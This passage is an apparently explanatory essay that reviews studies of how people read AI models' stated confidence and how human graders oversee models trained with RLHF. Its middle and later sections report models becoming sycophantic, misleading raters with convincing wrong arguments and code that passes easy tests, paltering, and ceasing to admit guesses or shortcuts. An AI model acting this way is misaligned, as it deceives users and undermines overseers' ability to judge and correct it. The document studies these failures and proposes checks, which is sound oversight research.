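An observer who knew both distributions would have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the stated confidence. With the overconfident AI, answers at 60% confidence were right only about 1% of the time, those at 70% were right 26% of the time, and those at 80% were right 95% of the time. A learner only had to find the confidence level at which the AI's answers switched from mostly wrong to mostly right. Seeing a confidence level used two or three times is enough to tell whether answers at that level are right 1% or 60% of the time.

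Overconfidence in practice is usually less blatant. If a system's "90%" answers are right 80% of the time, the formula given earlier implies that an overseer needs about 80 answers with that stated confidence to tell the two rates apart with a 10% risk of error.

The high error rate also helped, because fifty trials produced about 25 wrong answers to learn from. A system that is right 95% of the time would produce two or three. People were also told the correct answer immediately, and they had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. Li and Steyvers acknowledge these last two limits, and they did not test whether the learning lasted or carried over to another task.

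### Confidence in words

A language model's confidence is harder to decode when the model expresses it in words. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues built a dictionary assigning values to 115 phrases, based on psychological studies of how people interpret them. They then fitted a second dictionary to a model's graded answers, choosing the values that best predicted whether each answer was right. The two dictionaries differed a good deal for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of science questions.

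| Phrase | Meaning to people | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely certain" | 92% | 100% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |
| "Almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "Likely" | 66% | 0% |

The fitted values suggest that "I think" deserves more trust than "very likely", the opposite of how a user would ordinarily read these phrases. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the order, because 0% for "likely" is hard to believe as a literal success rate, and Duan and colleagues warn that values for rare phrases can be unstable.

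Each dictionary's score measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is equivalent to the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. On school mathematics problems, the human dictionary scored 41% for GPT-4o, so taking the model's phrases at their ordinary meaning was slightly worse than ignoring them. This is a mild, naturally occurring case of reversed confidence. The fitted dictionary raised the score to about 60%. By the same measure, the standard AI in the dots experiment would score 99.8% before rounding.

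Fitting a dictionary also takes more evidence than most users collect. Increasing the number of graded answers from 100 to 500 raised the score from about 52% to 60%. A formula can use all 500 answers, but an individual user probably can't remember that many.

The reliability of a system's stated confidence also varies with the language of the conversation. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to add expressions of confidence to their answers in five languages. Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, with rates from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak ones such as "I think".

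Rathi and colleagues then showed bilingual people hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. The researchers regard this as a risk because it cancels out the benefit of the extra hedging in Japanese. But people may also be interpreting the hedges sensibly, since a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt when it comes from a speaker who hedges most of the time.

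Even within one language, a phrase that expresses confidence doesn't have a fixed meaning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. Numbers avoid this ambiguity, but they aren't necessarily more informative. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), models trained to express their confidence in words did so almost as faithfully as a model trained to give numbers.

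Showing an AI's uncertainty in more detail can make oversight worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on how much detail an interface should give. Showing uncertainty for individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them find its errors. Showing it for the relations between items in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, seemingly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

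### One system, several tasks

An overseer who learns what "80%" means on one task may apply the same reading to another, where it could be wrong. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides some indirect evidence, using an AI assistant that did not state its confidence. In the study, 240 people each used this one assistant for three tasks, in random order. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

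Each task had ten trials. People chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. These estimates partly carried over between tasks, so if a person's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next.

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between unrelated tasks as an error. That standard seems too strict, since people didn't know that the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. Many would reasonably expect a system that fails at grammar to be weaker elsewhere. That expectation would have misled them here, and they had only ten trials to correct it.

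People also corrected their estimates slowly. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked them before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. They used the replies to work out how much past evidence each person's starting belief was worth, then calculated how far Bayes' rule would move it. Suppose someone starts at 70% and is as sure of this as if they had seen ten answers, seven of them right. One wrong answer should lower their estimate to 7/11, or 64%. People moved about half as far, which here would take them to 67%.

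After ten grammar trials with three right answers, this person's estimate should be 50%, but someone who updates at half speed would still be at about 60%. The true rate was 30%, so the short record accounts for more of the error than the slow updating does. The half-speed figure is also uncertain. The main analysis covers only 3,430 of the 7,200 trials because many people's replies to the hypothetical questions were too incoherent to use. Random error in the remaining replies would make people look slower than they were, although less strict checks gave similar results.

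People acted on the estimates. An estimate 20 points higher raised the odds of handing the next question to the AI by roughly 40%.

### Blame when the outcome comes late

In the dots experiment, each answer had its own outcome. In real work, users often follow or reject several pieces of advice before they see a result, and then have to work out which advice was responsible. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval strategy game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. One AI recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. A game lasted up to seven minutes with a decision every minute, so the final score could reflect as many as 14 recommendations.

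The defensive AI tended to send aircraft early and all at once, but players scored better by sending them late and gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They switched much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions.

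The evidence is limited because the analysis covers only 26 people, who played six games each. Parakh and Feigh also inferred blame from changes in strategy, but a player might delay attacks as a precaution without blaming the attacking AI. Players could also watch the score during the game, so the feedback was not entirely delayed. Half of the players saw the AIs' confidence, but the analysis pooled everyone and doesn't show whether seeing it helped.

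Still, the result fits the difficulty of judging calibration from few outcomes. An overseer who sees one outcome for every 14 recommendations can't tell how often the "80%" ones were right, and his record may not let him distinguish a badly calibrated adviser from a good one whose colleague made a mistake.

### When the overseer has an opinion too

Overseers who can judge a case themselves have to compare the AI's confidence with their own. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that the two are related. They asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. Each person made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

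People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's during the middle stage, and part of the shift remained after the AI was removed. Their accuracy did not change. Most people were already overconfident, though less confident than the AI, so the shift made their calibration worse. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time but 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points, and by 14 points if their confidence rises to 78%. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first stage, but this relationship had disappeared by the middle stage.

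Immediate feedback on each prediction reduced the drift. Without feedback, the gap between people's confidence and the AI's was clearly smaller in the last stage than in the first, but the group that received feedback showed no clear decrease.

Li and colleagues had no group that worked alone in all three stages, so practice may explain some of the change. They point out that some very confident people became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not produce. But people with unusually high scores on one measurement tend to score lower on the next anyway, so this is weak evidence.

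This drift could lead people to rely too little on an AI, because it makes them surer of their own answers. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibration more often rejected its correct advice, and their final decisions were less accurate.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides stronger evidence that people can discount an AI too much. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw an assessment from GPT-4o, which the researchers had already recalibrated so that statements rated 80% were true about 80% of the time. The right discount was therefore zero. The instructions explained the recalibration, and people saw the correct answer after every statement.

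People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. The totals are similar because two opposite effects offset each other. When the AI's stated confidence was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI.

This could mean that people distrusted the AI or that they trusted themselves too much. To distinguish these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave the AI's assessment and their own evidence. If the two were independent, a perfect reasoner would give each a weight of about 1 in log-odds. In a simple version of their model, people gave the AI's assessment a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6.

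Suppose that half of all statements are true, the AI's assessment is 80%, and a person's own evidence, correctly read, suggests 30%. Multiplying the odds gives 4 × 0.43 = 1.7, or a 63% chance that the statement is true. With the estimated weights of 0.8 on the AI's assessment and 1.6 on the person's own evidence, the odds become 4^0.8 × 0.43^1.6, or about 0.8, and the person calls the statement false.

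Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1 points. Both estimates depend on the assumption that everyone combines evidence in the same way. Simpler evidence also suggests overconfidence, since statements that people said were certainly false were true 29% of the time.

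Feedback after every statement did not correct this mistake. Accuracy improved little with practice, perhaps because the feedback showed whether the final answer was right but not how much weight each source deserved. Professionals may make a different mistake. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study in which radiologists gave their own information a weight of 0.87 and the AI only 0.26.

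As an AI improves, people lose more accuracy by giving its assessments too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its assessments as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, the model on its own was right about 86.4% of statements. People who saw its assessments and made the final decision would be right about only 83.0%.

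People can discount an AI's stated confidence too little or too much. People with the overconfident AI in the dots experiment discounted too little at first, while Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers discounted a calibrated AI that needed no discount. Only the dots experiment removed people's own opinions from the problem, and people learned best there.

### Which kind of inference people learned

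Li and Steyvers tested how people decode messages, but not the other two tasks described at the start, rating competence and recovering the strategy. Their participants learned which confidence figures went with right answers. Duan and colleagues also tested decoding, but used a formula instead of human learners. Rathi and colleagues measured how people read expressions of confidence, but not whether they learned to read them better.

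Biswas and colleagues tested how people rate an AI's competence, since their AI gave answers without stating its confidence. Parakh and Feigh's game comes closest to testing how people learn to read stated confidence, but players also had to decide which adviser had failed. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the AI in advance so that people could take its confidence at face value, and tested how people combine a reliable report with their own evidence. Li, Yang and colleagues studied how an AI's confidence changes people's confidence in themselves.

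None of these studies tested whether people can recover a reporting strategy. In the dots experiment, sincere overconfidence and deliberate exaggeration could have produced the same results across the 50 trials.

A small change to that experiment would show whether people had learned more than how often the AI is right at each confidence level. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, the experimenters could tell people that it will now be right 90% of the time instead of 50%, without changing how it states confidence when it is right or when it is wrong. An answer at 70% confidence would then be right 76% of the time, up from 26%. Someone who had only memorised the old rates would keep rejecting such answers, while someone who understood how the AI states its confidence would start accepting them at once.

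## Grading AI systems that are trained on the grades

Unlike the researchers who studied stated confidence, chatbot developers train their systems on people's grades, so a mistake that many graders share can become part of the reporting strategy that later graders face. The earlier argument from adaptation applies only if the reporter can guess the evaluator's discount. Training can have a similar effect without any guessing, because it makes whatever earned high grades more common.

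### How ratings become rewards

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts what people would choose.
3. They adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

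The third step rewards answers that look right to the graders. If the graders can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the reward model can't learn the difference from their choices.

A common formula for the second step, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

So if people prefer A 60% of the time, A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

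*Sycophancy* is a well-known result of this kind of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. They show how training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit. Suppose a user holds a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. In an idealised version of RLHF,

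new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

where β is the strength of the training. If the model agreed 30% of the time beforehand and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, training with β = 1 raises its rate of agreement to 39%, and β = 5 raises it to 76%. If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, the stronger training would have cut agreement to 5%.

With more than two possible answers, the effect of training at first depends on the average gap in scores rather than how often agreement wins. An agreeing answer could beat nine different corrections by 55 to 45 and lose to a tenth by 95 to 5. Its score would then be below the average for the corrections, so training would make agreement rarer.

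Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

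Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answer, but they did not test this.

Ratings also contain errors unrelated to agreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give a rating without having a settled opinion. When they removed the least consistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Random inconsistency tends to cancel out over many ratings, but a reward model could learn this kind as if it were a preference.

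### A strategy without a plan

A trained model's reporting strategy is how its statements vary with the information it has. A model can have such a strategy without having a plan or intending to deceive anyone. Researchers can measure part of the strategy directly because they can control the information in the prompt.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Bullshit* with a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a high-resolution screen. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or didn't say. The table shows what the assistant claimed before and after RLHF.

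| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Assuming the three situations are equally common, the share of "present" claims that the assistant's information supported fell from 73% to 39%. The share for "absent" claims changed little, from 75% to 79%. A customer should therefore have become much more sceptical of good news but not of bad news.

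The researchers also asked the assistant multiple-choice questions about the same features and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. After training, its claims followed these probabilities less closely. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant's statements had come to depend less on the facts, though it had not become much more confused about them. The trained assistant resembled reporter B in the earlier example, who misstates what she knows, more than reporter A, who is honest but poorly informed.

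A report can be one-sided without containing a false statement. *Paltering* means using true statements to mislead, as when an assistant praises an investment fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk. Liang and colleagues found that RLHF made paltering more frequent and more harmful. It is also hard to grade. When they asked people to identify paltering and three related faults, such as vague qualifiers and unsupported claims, agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model can hardly learn to penalise misleading omissions from ratings that agree so little.

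The training that produced the results in the table used another language model in place of human customers. The results show what a reward for immediate satisfaction can do to a small model, but they are weaker evidence of how often larger commercial systems mislead people.

### Raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment with human graders, compared people's verdicts on a model's answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Each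 task used 250 questions.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests. This rule imitated the raters' habit of writing two or three easy tests.

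| Task and reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the answers were barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts on the reading task were less accurate than random guesses.

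Less effort by the raters doesn't explain the change, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But the answers had changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for instance by starting with choice A and ending with choice B. After training, these arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Incorrect programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test that a rater wrote.

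Each rater saw a question only once and didn't know which version of the model produced the answer. The experiment therefore measures how raters cope with an unfamiliar strategy, not whether they could learn to discount it.

#### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that it cut the reading model's passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When the researchers supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

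They also restored the cuts while keeping the newer model. Accuracy then stayed close to 50% but no longer fell as the reward rose. The decline in the original setup therefore depended partly on the older model or on other details they had changed.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that many companies shorten texts to save computing power. Wen and colleagues also say they withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to check a long document.

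The critique is convincing about the reading task. It shows that training on human preferences doesn't generally teach a model to mislead, and that it can teach accuracy when the model and the grader have the relevant facts. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't overturned the finding that raters approved more wrong answers from the trained model. They also found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were shortened, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect there. The programming result is more reliable than the reading result, though it comes from only ten raters and a model that had to pass only two easy tests.

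### Does grading the same system repeatedly help?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people much more time and many more answers from one system. These details come from the paper's 2025 version. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each judged 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated a probability, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, then revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability.

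The researchers told all participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into the AI's answer.

The lists didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when most questions carried a $15 bonus for a correct answer. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time.

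Nobody needed any skill to reach 75%, since copying the AI would have achieved it. Beating that figure is harder than it sounds:

accuracy = 0.75 × share of right answers accepted + 0.25 × share of wrong answers rejected

If a system is right 75% of the time, then for each 1% of its right answers that a grader mistakenly rejects, he has to catch more than 3% of its wrong ones to raise his overall accuracy. If the system is right 95% of the time, he has to catch more than 19%. A tool that exposes errors can therefore lower a grader's overall accuracy if it also makes him doubt right answers, and this becomes more likely as systems improve.

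Online research made participants more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. If someone reads evidence correctly, research should on average lower the log-odds they give to a false answer. But the sources may have contributed, because web pages could also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Comparing people who had seen the AI's answer with people who hadn't, using only the questions it got wrong, would help separate the two explanations.

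Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, since their confidence rose less in those cases. However, they weren't told the correct answer after giving their final probability for each question. They saw 48 reports from the same source without the immediate feedback that people learned so much from in the dots experiment.

#### Experts who can see the mistake

Graders may also let an error stand even when they have the information to spot it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI,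 then asked each teacher for a mark.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were further from the fair mark if they thought the 5 came from an AI rather than a human. The researchers estimate that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The average gap was 1.39 points with the human label and 1.59 with the AI label, a difference of about 14%, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the statistical model. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

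Teachers who thought more highly of the AI's ability deferred more to its harsh mark, and Goulas and colleagues believe that teachers' views of its ability and responsibility explain over half of the effect. But on average, teachers rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague, so the label didn't simply make them think the mark came from a better grader. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says people take strictness as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most, so familiarity with AI doesn't guarantee careful grading.

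Each teacher marked only one exercise, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. The experiment shows a bias that people already have when they read an AI's report, but not whether repeated grading would remove it.

#### Choosing which AI to believe

People learned from repeated experience with AI systems in a trivia tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and played 24 games. Before each round, a team picked two AI teammates from a pool of systems known only by nicknames. On some questions, an AI could answer by itself, and the team could mute it if it made too many mistakes. On others, the players gave their own answer, saw each AI's answer with its confidence and an explanation, then chose a final answer.

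The teams' final answers were right 81% of the time, compared with 43% for their own first answers and 59% for those of a randomly chosen AI teammate. When a team's two AIs disagreed and one was right, how often the team picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 87.5% over the tournament, with the clearest gains on the hardest questions. Because 27.1% is well below the 50% expected from picking at random, some of the rise may be due to chance or to the different themes in each round.

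Players also learned which systems were generally reliable. In the in-person tournament, the order in which teams picked AIs matched the AIs' performance fairly closely, although players started with no information about them. Players were worse at deciding when to mute an AI. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment and 73% came too late.

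This experiment comes closest to letting the same people learn over many graded reports, but it mainly tested how they rate an AI's competence and decide when to use its answer. The AIs did not learn from the players. Wen and colleagues used models trained with a reward that imitated human ratings, but their raters had little chance to learn. Recchia and colleagues' participants saw many reports but no correct answers. None of the three experiments therefore tested whether graders can keep up with a system that is learning from their grades.

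### Critiques and debate

A second model can help a grader by pointing out a flaw that the grader can then check. The lists in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment were a mild form of this, since they suggested where the first answer might be wrong. Legal, medical and language experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The lists seem to have encouraged misplaced doubt, since participants who had them gained less confidence than others in the AI's right answers but just as much in its wrong ones.

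A full critique that names a specific error might do better, but the critic can miss the error too. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and co-authors in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they could write a correct one. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI assistance for graders had not tested that assistance on misleading errors, which matter most here.

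Even a simple second opinion can mislead. In the trivia tournament, teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, and 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed but one was right. Agreement was useful, but it also reinforced mistakes. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team did not adopt the other AI's right answer about 60% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% overall.

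In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In theory, the truth should be easier to defend than a falsehood. Recchia and colleagues tested a minimal version in a separate experiment with 192 people. Each person answered four questions with help from one of OpenAI's older models. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

| | Accuracy |
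|---|---|
| People alone, before using the AI | 55% |
| People who questioned the AI | 69% |
| People who read both arguments, then questioned the AI | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

The four-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The people who read both arguments did clearly better on questions the AI got wrong, although this result came from an exploratory analysis.

Both groups moved towards the AI's answer. An answer from a source that is right 75% of the time should multiply a person's odds by three. On average, people who had read both arguments multiplied theirs by 2.9, and the others by 5. The comparison is rough because everyone also learned something from questioning the AI, but it suggests that reading both arguments brought the average discount closer to the right size. However, the people who read both had a worse Brier score for their final probabilities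 than the other group, so it didn't help them judge which answers to discount.

Earlier experiments were more favourable to debate. Michael and co-authors in 2023, and Khan and co-authors in 2024, found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. But the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would have been right 50% of the time. It would be much harder for debate to beat a system that chooses its own answer and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with a method like debate than with a modern system's own answer and argument.

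Telling judges the right answer after each debate could help them learn which kinds of argument to distrust, but this would take a long time unless some kinds were much more reliable than others. By the earlier formula for telling two rates apart, a judge would need about 150 examples to distinguish a style of argument that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, with a 10% risk of error. If developers trained the debaters on the judges' decisions, the reliability of each style could change before the judges had learned it.

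### Reasoning and evidence that the grader can see

Many systems can show the steps behind an answer. These steps could help a grader more than the answer alone, because the grader can see a contradiction or an unsupported step before anyone knows the outcome. In Recchia and colleagues' smaller experiment, people answered correctly in 72 cases where the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

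Wen and colleagues found that their training made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent. If a grader looks for contradictions to spot wrong answers, training on those grades may remove the contradictions without improving the answers.

People also tend to look at the wrong features of an explanation. Gor and colleagues measured how well single features of the AIs' explanations predicted which answers were right and which ones players chose. An automated rating of how well the explanation understood the question predicted correct answers 76% of the time, and a rating of its coherence did so 72% of the time. Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations, which predicted their choices 70% of the time. Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence from the question, was among the best predictors of both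 correctness and players' choices. Players also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues, but this is only a correlation because the tournament did not vary the explanations at random.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which studied people fact-checking AI answers. An AI assistant improved people's accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. One reason may be that people put in less effort when the AI is confident, as Agarwal and colleagues found with their fact-checkers.

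Evidence can still mislead graders when the system being graded selects it. Wen and colleagues' trained model sometimes quoted fragments of a passage that supported a wrong answer, which misled even raters who checked the quotations. A grader also needs to know what else the passage contained. Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't necessarily make its final report more balanced either. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues found that this instruction increased paltering (misleading people with selected true statements) and empty rhetoric.

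### Admissions of doubt and shortcuts

A model could also report its own failings, for example by stating that it guessed or skipped a test. Graders can learn things from such admissions that they can't learn from the outcome, because a correct answer may have been a lucky guess. But ordinary grading can train a model to stop making them. If raters prefer a report without the admission 60% of the time, the earlier formula implies that training with β = 5 would cut a model's rate of admitting a problem from 50% to 12%.

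After RLHF, the shopping assistant rarely expressed uncertainty, even when it had no information about the feature. When it did express uncertainty, this was still roughly as good a sign as before that it had no information. If the three situations are equally common, the assistant had no information in 64% of those cases before training and 57% after. Reports that expressed no doubt changed most in meaning, because they were no longer much reason to think that the assistant knew the answer.

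The investment game described earlier suggests a remedy. Reporters there admitted that an investment was bad far more often once evaluators agreed to invest partially anyway. Developers could try something similar by grading an admission separately from the work, so that a model isn't penalized for disclosing a shortcut. But they would have to check whether the admission was true. If every admission earned a reward, a model could learn to add one to every report, and graders would learn nothing from it.

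### Outcomes and known answers

Another approach is to change when people grade. A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a conversation hasn't used the product yet, so her rating depends on expectations that the assistant has just shaped. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the purchase and its result, and showed both to the rater before the rating.

In one study, customers scored between −1, for buying a product without the feature they needed, and 1, for buying the cheapest suitable one. Buying nothing scored 0. When a shopping assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but customers' average score fell below 0. When the ratings came after the simulated result of the purchase, both satisfaction and the score rose. A language model supplied the ratings for training, but an online study with people also found better choices and higher satisfaction with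 the assistant trained on the later ratings.

The simulation can contain mistakes, but the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating as long as its claims don't affect the simulated result. Simulation works well for facts that someone can look up, such as a screen's resolution, but the results of legal advice or a research report are harder to simulate. Grading by results can also reward accuracy instead of honesty, as it did in the nested-balls game when one outcome was very likely.

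The most direct check is to ask about cases where the grader already knows the answer. If he also controls what the model knows, he can see how it turns information into claims, which he can't see from an ordinary record of reports and outcomes. He may not need many cases. Before RLHF, the shopping assistant claimed 12% of the time that a missing feature was present, and afterwards it did so 68% of the time. A grader could ask about four products that he has told it lack the feature, and conclude that it has the post-RLHF strategy if it makes at least two false claims. He would be wrong about 7% of the time if it had the pre-RLHF strategy and about 10% of the time if it had the post-RLHF strategy.

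Known answers can also improve training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers instead of answers rated highly by a simulation of human raters, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

These checks are only as informative as the cases they include. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, some programs passed all of a rater's own three to five tests but failed harder ones. Similarly, someone who checks a model only on easy questions could wrongly conclude that it is also honest on hard ones, which are often the questions nobody can answer reliably.
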